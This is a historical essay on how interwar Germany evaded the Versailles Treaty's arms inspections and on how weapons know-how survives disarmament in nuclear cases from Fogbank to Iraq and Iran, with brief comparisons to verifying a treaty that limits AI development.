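Lohmann also lost a great deal of money. He paid for attempts to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice and to make motor fuel from potatoes. He founded a bacon company to take the British market from the Danes, partly because its fast refrigerator ships could carry troops in a war. It was bankrupt by mid-1927. He gave more than $2.5 million to Phoebus, a film company with only about $1 million in capital, hoping that its foreign offices would house spies. When Phoebus got into trouble, a Berlin newspaper exposed his dealings with it in August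 1927. He had kept several of the grants secret from his superiors, who had little reason to notice because secrecy was a normal part of his job.

The government forced Lohmann to retire and put secret projects under a commission made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national accounting office. The navy then gave control of its hidden money to an ordinary budget officer who could not start projects himself. The CIA study describes the later operations as considerably larger than Lohmann's, but its own figures hardly support that. It puts the secret budget at $1.7 million in 1928 and $5.25 million in 1933, whereas Lohmann had controlled nearly $30 million over less than five years. The later programme may have wasted less money.

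The shell firms also reappeared. The navy dissolved Mentor Bilanz in April 1928, although nobody had exposed it, but its two working groups carried on with the same tasks. That autumn they became Igewit, an "engineering office for business and technology" that rented one floor of a Berlin office building. One group dealt with military questions, and the other designed submarines under Friedrich Schürer, one of the engineers who had advised Argentina. Igewit organised the secret training and trials in Finland. When a shell firm closes, its owners lose only a name and a lease, and the same is probably true of the shell companies that buy AI chips.

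Scherff's outline divides the navy's evasions into periods according to who knew about them. Until the Lohmann affair, the navy armed without the knowledge of the government or parliament. From 1928 the government tacitly approved, but parliament still did not know. From 1933 the government directed the rearmament itself and disguised it. The first period shows a problem for any inspection system that starts from declarations, because a minister who signed one in 1925 might have believed all of it and still have left out the submarine programme. But the outline is the navy's own version, and some ministers knew more than it suggests. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, had given Lohmann a nearly free hand.

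### Testing and training on foreign soil

Neutral countries were willing to buy submarines, but work on tanks, military aircraft and poison gas needed open land, live ammunition and a government that would keep the work secret. The Soviet Union had all three. It had not signed the Treaty of Versailles and did not join the League of Nations until 1934, so neither the control commission nor the League had any right to inspect there. It also wanted German technology. When the two countries restored relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922, their armies were already negotiating in secret.

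The German army first tried to build factories in the Soviet Union. Junkers, the aircraft maker, agreed in late 1922 to make military aircraft at Fili, near Moscow, with money from the army. The army founded a shell firm, Gefu, to channel funds to this and other ventures, including a poison gas plant. These projects mostly failed. Soviet orders fell far short of what Junkers expected, the company quarrelled with the army over who should bear the losses, and by the end of 1926 newspapers were reporting on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union.

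Schools and test sites worked better, because they needed less capital and suited both armies. There were three main ones:

| Site | Purpose | Years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow | Fighter pilots, observers and aircraft prototypes | 1925–1933 |
| Kama, near Kazan | Tank crews and tank prototypes | 1929–1933 |
| Tomka, on the lower Volga | Poison gas | 1928–1933 |

Lipetsk started with about 50 fighters that the German army had bought from Fokker in the Netherlands. Pilots left the army on paper and travelled there as civilians. The school trained about 120 fighter pilots and about 100 observers, and its staff tested new aircraft by German firms such as Heinkel and Arado. These were few pilots for a war, but enough to provide instructors and squadron leaders for a much larger air force later.

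At Kama, German and Soviet officers took courses together in theory, driving and gunnery, though only a few dozen Germans completed them. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler-Benz secretly built ten prototype tanks in Germany, called them "tractors", and sent them to Kama for trials. The designs were never mass-produced, but the engineers learned what broke down and the officers learned what a tank crew needed. At Tomka, specialists tested ways to spread gas from aircraft and artillery shells, and Soviet chemists watched and took part.

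Hitler's government closed all three sites in 1933. Kama and Tomka had opened after the control commission left Germany at the start of 1927, when no resident inspectors remained to evade. The army still preferred to work abroad because tanks are loud and hard to hide, and foreign diplomats and journalists travelled freely in Germany. German pacifists and opposition deputies did too, and they could publish what they saw.

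Krupp and Rheinmetall continued developing guns more discreetly, by taking stakes in foreign arms makers. In the early 1920s, Krupp let the Swedish company Bofors use its patents and received a large block of shares. Krupp engineers then worked on artillery in Sweden, and historians usually trace the German 88 mm anti-aircraft gun to that group. Rheinmetall bought a factory at Solothurn, Switzerland, in 1929 and developed automatic weapons there, including a 20 mm gun that became the basis of the German forces' standard light anti-aircraft gun. Both companies kept their designers working, tested the weapons on foreign ranges and could sell them to anyone.

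Foreign hosts had their own reasons to cooperate. Sweden and Switzerland gained an arms industry, and Finland and Turkey gained submarines at a good price. None had promised the Allies that it would look for German capital in its companies.

### Parts made ready in advance

By the early 1930s the navy had designs, prototypes, trained men and a secret budget, but it had no submarines. It prepared to shorten the time between deciding to build a submarine and completing it.

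The navy had already used this approach for smaller weapons. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded it since 1928, described some examples in his Nuremberg testimony, transcribed by Harvard Law School's Nuremberg Trials Project. In 1932 he had torpedo tubes fitted to fast motorboats for testing, one boat at a time, and removed after each test, so that only one boat was armed at any moment. On the coast, the navy built empty platforms for anti-aircraft guns where the Allies had not allowed any batteries, and crews could have set up the guns quickly in an attack. Raeder was on trial and had good reason to call such measures trivial, and many of them were individually. Together, they allowed the navy to keep to the permitted numbers from day to day but exceed them at short notice.

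These details came from a list of treaty violations that the navy drew up in September 1933. Beside an entry on submarine parts, an official had written: "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied." Raeder testified that this was one of the explanations an expert had given Germany's representative at the Geneva disarmament conference. His lawyer argued that the treaty banned only building or buying whole submarines, so parts were allowed. Asked why the navy had hidden something that was allowed, Raeder agreed that Hitler wanted to avoid disturbing the coming naval talks with Britain.

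Schuessler (1937), in *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, a secret history written for the naval high command, records that the navy's special budget was "greatly increased" after 1933 and that the need for concealment was the only remaining limit on Raeder's freedom to build. According to the Nuremberg judgment (reproduced on the French website PHDN), Hitler ordered Raeder in June 1934 to keep submarine construction secret.

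In 1934 the designers began to return to Germany. Deutsche Werke, the Kiel yard that was to build U-1, set up a submarine design office early that year, and Germaniawerft did the same in the autumn. Engineers from IvS joined them one after another. By then the navy also had a submarine school in Kiel, whose stated purpose was to teach defence against submarines. Scherff's outline dates the school to 1932, and Rössler dates it to 1933.

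Meanwhile, the yards collected parts. A few months into the war, the Auckland Star (1939) reported that they had quietly gathered hull sections and that engine makers had received large orders for diesel engines, supposedly for coastal shipping. A wartime newspaper is weak evidence on its own, but Raeder confirmed that parts were made in 1934 and 1935, and Scherff lists "preparation for rapid assembly" among the navy's measures in connection with the Finnish prototype.

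By December 1934 the navy had less need of IvS, and a New York Times report on the company's ties to the German navy had damaged its business. On December 12 the naval command decided to transfer its shares in the company to the shipyards and end the official relationship on March 16, 1935. From then on, designers would do all the work on German submarines in Germany. On March 16 Hitler announced that Germany would no longer observe the treaty's military limits. Three months later Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement that, according to the Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *Kriegsmarine*, allowed Germany a surface fleet 35% as large as Britain's and a submarine force 45% as large.

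| Date | Step | Status of the submarine ban |
|---|---|---|
| May 1933 | Yard in Turku launches the Type II prototype | In force |
| 1934 | Design offices open in Kiel | In force |
| 1934–35 | Manufacturers make hull sections and other parts | In force |
| February 11, 1935 | Workers in Kiel lay the keel of U-1 | In force |
| March 16, 1935 | Hitler renounces the military limits | Germany rejects it, but no Allied power has released Germany from it |
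| June 15, 1935 | Yard launches U-1 | As above |
| June 18, 1935 | Britain and Germany sign the naval agreement | Britain accepts German submarines |
| June 29, 1935 | U-1 enters service | As above |

Sources sometimes confuse the first submarine's launch with its entry into service. In the English transcript, Raeder says it was launched at the end of June, but in the French text published by the Université de Caen it entered service then, which is correct.

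By the time Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines at all, the navy had finished the design, the prototype and the parts, and had laid the keel of U-1 and launched it. Only the last eleven days of fitting out remained. Germany's rebuilding time was eleven days measured from the signing of the agreement, four and a half months from the laying of U-1's keel, and nearly five years from the order for the Finnish prototype. The two shorter times were possible only because of the earlier work, which was done outside Germany.

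By June 1935, however, Germany was also using its submarine building as a bargaining tactic. *Germany's Infringements of the Naval Clauses of the Treaty of Versailles* (2016), an appendix to the book *Hitler's Strategy*, points out that the German government announced before the talks that it was building submarines, to press Britain to accept its proposals. The appendix also finds that, up to the end of 1934, the many small evasions had done little to create a new navy. That is true of the ships themselves. The first boats were small coastal ones, and Germany went to war in September 1939 with only 57 submarines. But the years abroad had given it tested designs and people who knew how to build and handle submarines.

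## What did the inspectors detect, what did they miss, and why did so little follow?

The inspectors were good at finding weapons and factories on German soil. They found far less of the work that consisted of drawings, training and bank transfers, even when it was done in Berlin, where they had their headquarters. Journalists and politicians exposed some of it in the 1920s, and much of the rest became known after the Allies captured the German navy's files in 1945.

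| What Germany was hiding | Who brought it to light | What the Allies did |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus rifles, machine guns and artillery | Inspectors and paid informers | Had the weapons destroyed |
| Unconverted arms factories, a disguised General Staff, short-term military training | Inspectors, in the general inspection of 1924–25 | Kept troops in the northern Rhineland for another year |
| Arms production in the Soviet Union | *Manchester Guardian*, December 1926 | Withdrew the control commission as planned |
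| The navy's secret funds | *Berliner Tageblatt*, August 1927, in part | No recorded protest |
| The submarine built in Spain | A Communist deputy, in the debate about the funds | No recorded protest |
| 185 guns and mortars from the Baltic fortresses | Captured navy files, 1945 | Used the files as trial evidence |

### What could be found by searching

According to Tanner, one factory in Saxony had hidden 600 barrels for 105 mm guns, more than seven times the 84 howitzers of that calibre that the treaty allowed the whole German army. The commission also accused Germany of concealing surplus arms and the military training of young people. Its report, summarised in the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), was the basis for the Allied demands of June 1925.

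Many weapons had disappeared before the inspectors arrived. Admiral Raeder testified at Nuremberg in 1946 that men had taken large numbers of rifles and machine guns home to farms after the First World War, and that others had later collected them. He was trying to explain why the navy still had too many small arms in 1933 (International Military Tribunal, *Cent trente et unième journée*, 1946).

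Between the signing of the treaty and its taking effect, the navy had also set up new batteries with modern guns on the North Sea coast, according to Scherff's outline of the navy's history, which prosecutors read to the International Military Tribunal (1945). The outline also records the rescue of the 185 guns and mortars, which went to the army. According to another entry, the navy moved some of its offices into civilian ministries, and in August 1919 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, proposed putting its construction department into Berlin's technical university. An inspector counting naval staff would have missed anyone who had become a civil servant or a lecturer.

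### Informers

The commission could not search everywhere, so it paid for information. Tanner quotes a secret report from the commission's armaments branch that allowed rewards of up to 2.5% of the material's value, capped at 10,000 marks, and only if a search found something. Germany funded these rewards, because they came from money its government had to advance for the commission's allowances.

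The reward may not have stayed attractive for long. If the limit was in paper marks and the commission never raised it, inflation had cut its value to about $50 by January 1922 and to less than a dollar by January 1923.

Tanner also repeats the commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it a nearly perfect information system. The number cannot be right. Germany had a little over 60 million people, so there would have been about one report for every three of them. Over the 39 and a half months of inspections, 20 million reports would come to almost 17,000 a day, or about 57 a day for each of the 291 officers on Tanner's chart of the commission. Tanner gives no reference for the figure, which may be a misprint or a count of something else. The system was also not nearly perfect, since it did not lead the inspectors to Mentor Bilanz, the navy's shell firm in Berlin.

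Informing about hidden weapons could be fatal. In 1920 Maria Sandmayr, a maid in Bavaria, tried to tell the German authorities about weapons she had seen at a country house where she had worked. She went to the wrong address, and her name reached the local citizens' militia. In October somebody strangled her and left a notice by her body calling her a traitor. No court convicted anyone. In 1923 members of the Black Reichswehr, a reserve force that the army disguised as labour units, murdered several comrades they suspected of betraying it. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the far right between 1919 and 1922, 326 of them unpunished. Most of the murders had nothing to do with arms caches, but an informer could see how little protection the courts offered.

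The courts treated journalists more severely. In 1925 the pacifist Berthold Jacob reported that some of the roughly 80 soldiers drowned in a ferry accident were short-term volunteers, whom the treaty forbade the army to train. Germany's supreme court convicted him and his editor, Fritz Küster, of treason in 1928. In 1931 it sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, to 18 months in prison over an article on the secret air force. The court held that citizens owed loyalty to their own state and could not defend themselves by showing that what they had revealed was illegal. Anyone who knew about a breach therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet, and the treaty gave the Allies no way to protect those who spoke.

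### Two newspaper exposures

The commission had an early hint of military dealings between Germany and the Soviet Union. In July 1920, during the Soviet war with Poland, it asked the German government to stop a train returning 100 cannon and 10,000 guns to Russia, which Germany had taken from Soviet soldiers interned on its territory. The government ignored the request. Tanner, who takes the story from the French writer Paul Roques, adds that the commission never found hard evidence of the later cooperation, partly because the army hid its extent from German politicians too.

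The evidence came from German Social Democrats, who told the *Manchester Guardian* in December 1926 that the German military had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and imported them. Some of their material came from the aircraft maker Junkers, which had sent members of parliament a memorandum about its losses at the Fili factory. Within days, the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission. On December 16 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann repeated the charges in parliament, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day. The Soviet side confirmed the story. None of this changed the Allies' decision, and the gas-testing station at Tomka and the tank school at Kama both opened after the arrangement had become public.

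The second exposure came from a financial journalist. Kurd Wenkel of the *Berliner Tageblatt* had been following the decline of the film company Phoebus and suspected that it had official support. According to the CIA study, a former director named Isenburg, who had resigned in disgust the year before, told Wenkel about the government-guaranteed loans that Captain Lohmann had arranged. Wenkel checked the story and published it on August 8 and 9, 1927.

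Wenkel misunderstood what he had found and thought that the navy was using films to strengthen the political right. He mentioned Lohmann's connection with the Berliner Bankverein, which paid for most of the secret projects, but did not pursue it. The bank's private shareholders were angry about their losses and might well have talked.

The cabinet tried to keep the story at that level. It suspended Lohmann, opened an inquiry and put pressure on the *Tageblatt*, which silenced Wenkel. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx asked the party leaders to be discreet. Two radical journals went on publishing until October, but they lacked good contacts in the navy and industry. Lohmann escaped a court-martial, partly because investigators found he had stolen nothing and partly because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations.

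Parliament still had to vote money to repay the Phoebus loans. Before the debate, the cabinet announced that the defence minister and the navy's commander would resign, which gave the deputies someone to blame. Only Ernst Schneller, a young Communist, raised the treaty. He correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping in order to prepare an attack on the Soviet Union. The mainstream German papers did not print his charges. The French news agency Havas reported them routinely, without comment.

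The foreign press missed the treaty breach. The American embassy's reports were short and did not address why Lohmann had done such odd things. The CIA study also found no record in the German foreign ministry's files of a conversation about the affair with the British or French embassy, and concluded that both governments had probably chosen to ignore it. That is a guess, because its author had no access to British or French diplomatic reports. The two countries' intelligence services may not have noticed the breach.

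Both stories began with a quarrel over money, and neither source was trying to enforce the treaty. Some people lost their jobs because of the exposures, but the work continued under new names. For example, the Allies had allowed the navy some aircraft to tow targets for anti-aircraft practice, and Severa, the navy's disguised flying service, employed former naval pilots to fly them. Raeder testified that the new defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, dissolved Severa in the summer of 1928 and founded another company for similar tasks that autumn.

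### The navy's own account

Two of the captured documents show how the evasion looked from inside. Prosecutors numbered them C-156 and C-32.

C-156 is the secret history that Schuessler wrote in 1937. It has 76 pages of text, and Raeder told his interrogators that all the navy's senior commands knew of it. The table of contents, which a prosecutor read to the International Military Tribunal, begins with "defensive actions" against the treaty from 1918 to 1923. The navy saved coastal guns from destruction, removed ammunition and small arms, and limited the demolition of the island fortress of Heligoland. Schuessler had reason to exaggerate these achievements. He had directed the navy's budget department, including its secret budget, until 1934, and he wanted recognition for men who had worked unseen.

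C-32, a survey of the navy's armament dated September 9, 1933, is a working document and in some ways better evidence. It has 30 entries for equipment and 14 for organisation, with a column of remarks that officials could use to answer complaints. The best-known remark is about submarine parts, which an official considered hard to detect and easy to deny.

Most of the others assumed that somebody would notice. The prosecutor read out eight remarks, and six of them were excuses for things in plain view, as the International Military Tribunal transcript shows:

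- The navy had moved guns from the North Sea to the Baltic because repairs were cheaper there.
- The guns on the minesweepers were only for training, and other countries armed theirs too.
- Some coastal guns were larger than the treaty allowed, but there were fewer of them.
- Extra fortification at Kiel was purely defensive.
- The surplus of machine guns "can be made light of".
- The guns on fishery protection boats were for warning shots.

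The officials evidently did not expect detection to do them much harm. The commission had been gone for more than six years by then, so their audience was the diplomats at the Geneva disarmament conference.

Raeder called the breaches insignificant, and some were. The navy had 43,000 gas masks instead of the permitted 22,500, but only 87,000 of the 134,000 shells it was allowed for its 105 mm guns. The entries on industry were more serious because they showed that factories without Allied approval were making military equipment, among them a Krupp plant in Magdeburg equipped to make anti-aircraft guns and shells.

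### Why knowledge did not lead to action

Raeder told the court that when the naval inspectors left Kiel in 1925, their chief, a British officer whose name the transcript gives as Fenshow, told the Germans not to imagine he had believed them. According to Raeder, the officer said they had not spoken one true word, but had put their statements so skilfully that the inspectors could believe them, and he was grateful. Raeder had a motive to tell this story, since it made the violations look trivial and the Allies complicit. If it is true, the officer had seen through the declarations and preferred not to argue.

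His superiors had similar preferences. Britain had mainly worried about the German fleet, which was already gone, and Lloyd George's government had wanted Germany disarmed partly so that Britain could bring its conscripts home. British officials tended to believe that the Germans were acting in good faith but could not carry out every term in time, for technical and political reasons. France saw the inspections as part of containing a country that would want revenge even under a democratic government. French officials wanted to punish violations by occupying territory, which the British suspected was a way of crippling Germany permanently. The two governments therefore interpreted a hidden arms store differently, and more evidence could not settle that disagreement. The British also had reason to discount reports from a commission that the French led.

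The Allies also had few penalties between a note of protest, which did Germany no harm, and sending in an army. The threat to occupy the Ruhr had worked, but the occupation itself nearly ended the inspections. Keeping troops in the northern Rhineland after January 1925 was a milder measure and produced some compliance, but the Germans suspected that France was using the violations as a pretext to hold on to territory.

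The political settlement of 1925 then made enforcement unwelcome. In the Locarno treaties, negotiated that October and signed in December, Germany accepted its western borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, thought a settlement with Germany mattered more than the remaining disarmament demands. General Morgan, a British officer who had served on the commission, later claimed that the Allies withdrew it to secure the Locarno treaties. Tanner agrees at least that German violations virtually stopped being an issue afterwards, and adds that the Allies had come to fear an alliance between Germany and the Soviet Union more than the violations themselves. On that view, the *Guardian*'s revelations may even have strengthened the case for leniency, because harsher treatment could have pushed Germany closer to the Soviet Union.

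By the time the *Tageblatt* articles appeared, the commission had closed and nobody was responsible for following them up. Only the League's Council could have ordered an investigation, and Germany was a member.

### Did the evasions matter?

In May 1940, as Germany was about to invade France, Lloyd George defended his record by telling the House of Commons that Germany had been "completely disarmed" by 1931. Morgan, defending his own record, replied in the *Daily Telegraph* that the democratic governments had never disarmed it. He said the army had trained 500,000 men between 1920 and 1923, five times its permitted strength.

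Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of these extra soldiers. Even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, its army would not have matched the French active forces alone, and it had no heavy weapons. The same holds for the fleet, as *Germany's Infringements of the Naval Clauses of the Treaty of Versailles* found. From 1933 on, Germany built most of what it fought with in 1939, using government money on a scale that no secret fund could have supplied.

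The opposing argument concerns research, testing and design, where Tanner considers the violations more serious because they kept German industry from falling behind in aircraft, tanks, ships and chemical weapons. The part of Scherff's outline read to the International Military Tribunal describes Lohmann's projects as a foundation for the rapid rebuilding from 1935. Schuessler claimed that the secret work had created the first condition for rearmament, but also that it could achieve only a little until Hitler put the whole country behind it.

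The two sides mostly measure different things. By 1932 the evasions had given Germany few additional weapons, but they had shortened the time it would need to build new ones. Submarines are the clearest case. Without the boats built in Spain and Finland, the navy would have had to start with prototypes once it was free to build submarines, which would probably have delayed it by a few years. The value of that delay depends on whether Britain and France would have used it, and their conduct after 1926 gives little reason to think they would have.

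Some also blame the disarmament itself. Groener wrote in 1933 that abolishing conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. This argument was convenient for him, because he had overseen part of the secret rearmament as defence minister. Tanner concludes that, over the long term, resentment of the foreign inspectors outweighed any gain in security. The inspectors were certainly unpopular, and crowds stoned their cars in Ingolstadt and Passau.

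### How far the comparison reaches

An agreement to roll back AI would have some advantages over Versailles and some disadvantages. Germany had lost a war and had no part in writing the terms, and the general disarmament that was supposed to follow never came. Germany's only gain from the inspections was that they eventually ended. Under a mutual agreement, such as one between the United States and China, each side would have inspectors in the other's country and would lose that access if it obstructed the other side's inspectors. Officials and engineers might also find it easier to report a breach of terms that their own government had chosen.

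Equal partners would find it harder to punish each other. Nobody could occupy a province of the United States or China to enforce a treaty, and a government that found a violation would have the same motives Britain had in 1926 to overlook it for the sake of good relations.

AI inspectors would also be looking for different objects. The inspectors in Germany got their best results with things like gun barrels, which are heavy and have one obvious purpose. The weights of a frontier model fit on a few disks, so the German record probably overstates how well anyone could find hidden copies. Large numbers of chips are closer to artillery, since they need buildings and power, but inspectors could see them without knowing what they can do. In the late 1930s Germany told Britain that the battleship *Scharnhorst*, which British observers could see whenever it put to sea, displaced 26,000 tons. The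 real figure, given in a document that prosecutors submitted to the International Military Tribunal, was 31,300.

Finally, weapons took a long time to build. The Allies had more than eight years between the *Guardian*'s report and Hitler's announcement in March 1935 that he was ignoring the treaty's military limits. Someone who kept a copy of a deleted model could run it again within hours.

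## Does weapons know-how fade when the weapons are gone?

The German submarine designers stayed in practice because the navy found them customers abroad. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi thought that some of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons might be lost if nobody practised making them, although people often say the weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. People learn it from those they work with or by practising themselves. If bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, some of the skill would disappear with the last designers.

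### The evidence from the bomb makers

MacKenzie and Spinardi's paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 its physicists had already worked out the idea of an atomic bomb in some detail. Its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory was for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that molten plutonium would not attack. Physics alone was therefore not enough, but some of what the physicists lacked may have been in metallurgy textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the historical record does not settle this.

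In interviews, American bomb designers said that by the late 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction was pretty good if the yield came within 25% of it. One had tried to put all his knowledge into a secret textbook and had given up. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the whole country had about fifty good ones. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that calculation could not replace experience. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

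The last kind of evidence is how the bomb spread. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers tried to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory. The British still took five years and changed the design. However, both countries had to build the industry that made their plutonium, so these times do not show how hard the design was.

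Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it could use the national stock of bomb material and read the Los Alamos files. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, fizzled, and the first was too weak to bring down its test tower. But Livermore had chosen an untried design, so even this case is ambiguous.

Others think the knowledge matters much less. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes bomb design and assembly as relatively simple compared with obtaining the uranium or plutonium. The best evidence for that view is a 1960s experiment at Livermore. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and gave them only unclassified information. After about three years they had a credible design on paper. However, when they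 wanted a test, experienced designers worked out what the result would have been, and the experiment did not cover manufacturing, where Los Alamos had met most of its trouble.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone starting now knows a bomb is possible, can buy computers and machine tools the first designers lacked, and can recruit from the nuclear power industry. They also concede that a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees designed. They therefore conclude only that losing tacit knowledge would slow rearmament. After a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal would take considerable effort even with detailed records, and other countries might notice in time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss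 of its materials and institutions.

### Fogbank

The United States has lost and recovered at least one piece of weapons know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, was preparing to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank, which had last been made in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old factory.

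The NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank but dropped the idea because it had made the material before and was confident it could do so again. Its new plant in Tennessee opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency programme failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008.

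GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of this on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad management contributed at least as much as lost skills to the trouble with remaking Fogbank. The audit supports this. The NNSA had stopped work at the pilot plant for a while to pay for other programmes, and the plant's late opening used up half of the two years the agency had set aside for relearning the process. But better management would not have solved the whole problem. Engineers at Los Alamos later traced the bad batches to an impurity in the original raw material. The process depended on this impurity, but the modern plant had removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known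 that it mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

The loss was real, but it only caused a delay. The United States also had great advantages in recovering the process, including a pilot plant, old warheads that still contained the material, and national laboratories to study them.

### South Africa

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before anyone could inspect them. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled a small arsenal, which had consisted of six finished bombs and a seventh partly built. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had never checked the dismantling of nuclear weapons. South Africa also said it had already destroyed the drawings and software, according to Nonpro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). South African History Online puts the number of destroyed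 documents at about 12,000 and links their destruction to fears that a later government might rebuild the weapons. Destroying the papers made rebuilding harder, but it also removed much of the evidence that the programme was over.

The inspectors checked for hidden bombs by accounting for the uranium. Each bomb needed tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and South Africa had one pilot plant that could make it. If the country had hidden a bomb, some of the plant's output would be missing. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the IAEA compared the plant's operating records with its accounts from the same years and analysed the material itself. This work took hundreds of person-days.

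The weapons themselves took only about 30. The job went to Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that everything South Africa had declared about its weapons work proved true as far as anyone could determine. He could not look into the foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs.

The inspectors were confident partly because of the accounts and partly because South Africa let them go wherever they asked, including places it had no legal duty to open. The main picture was clear within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. Sorting out some of the uranium in the waste took another two years.

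After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could not make its engineers forget how to build them. The country also kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection. In 2004 the IAEA stopped its special checks on the old weapons equipment. That same year, in a local factory, South African police found parts of an enrichment plant meant for Libya. One of the businessmen involved had supplied South Africa's own nuclear programme under apartheid. The know-how that the South African state had first paid for had survived and was being used for a foreign customer.

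Some of the inspectors' know-how faded. According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its day-to-day files on South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. All the inspectors who went there have retired, and many have died.

### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected three sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. Iraq had bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies and produced at least five designs. MacKenzie considers the programme a good test of whether a country can make up for missing tacit knowledge by buying equipment and software. It had still not succeeded after about fifteen years, and he cites a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so lack of skill was not the only cause of delay.

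After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and left out all the secret work. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings in Baghdad and, after a stand-off of several days in a car park, left with thousands of pages, including two progress reports on the bomb. Iraq handed over many more documents in 1995, after the general who had run the programme defected to Jordan. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995, a hundred times what he had needed for the South African weapons.

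From 1994 the inspectors also monitored what Iraq's scientists would need to restart weapons work. They kept a register of machine tools across the country and returned, mostly to ordinary factories, to check the serial numbers. By 1998 they had made about 1,500 visits and interviews.

The inspectors' knowledge of Iraq's weapons programs had gaps. In 1991 they feared that their mission might end within months, so they destroyed some equipment before studying it, including parts that would have shown how Iraq's centrifuge designs had developed. When they later asked about such equipment, Iraqi officials replied that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed. Iraq had also secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not document it properly. One Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, had buried centrifuge parts and drawings in his garden, and he dug them up for the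 Americans in 2003.

Inspections stopped at the end of 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not resume for almost four years. In that time, doubts about the missing records turned into claims that weapons existed. The American analysts working on Iraq were mostly new, and Kelley writes that much of the information governments gave the inspectors in 2002 repeated suspicions the inspectors had dealt with ten years earlier. In October 2002 President George W. Bush also cited Saddam Hussein's meetings with his nuclear scientists as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

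The inspectors who returned that winter found nothing to support this, but their evidence did not persuade the United States government, which expected to find weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then confirmed that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team also judged that the programme's "intellectual capital" had decayed since then. Iraq's know-how had faded, but outsiders could establish this only by occupying the country.

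### Iran

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and years of sanctions and negotiation led to the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer monitoring of its enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. But Iran still had the knowledge. It had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003 and kept the files, tens of thousands of pages of which Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

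While the deal held, the inspectors could be fairly confident without controlling that knowledge, because they could count what Iran needed to use it. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018, partly because critics thought Iran could still cheat in secret. Iran then gradually stopped keeping its side of the deal.

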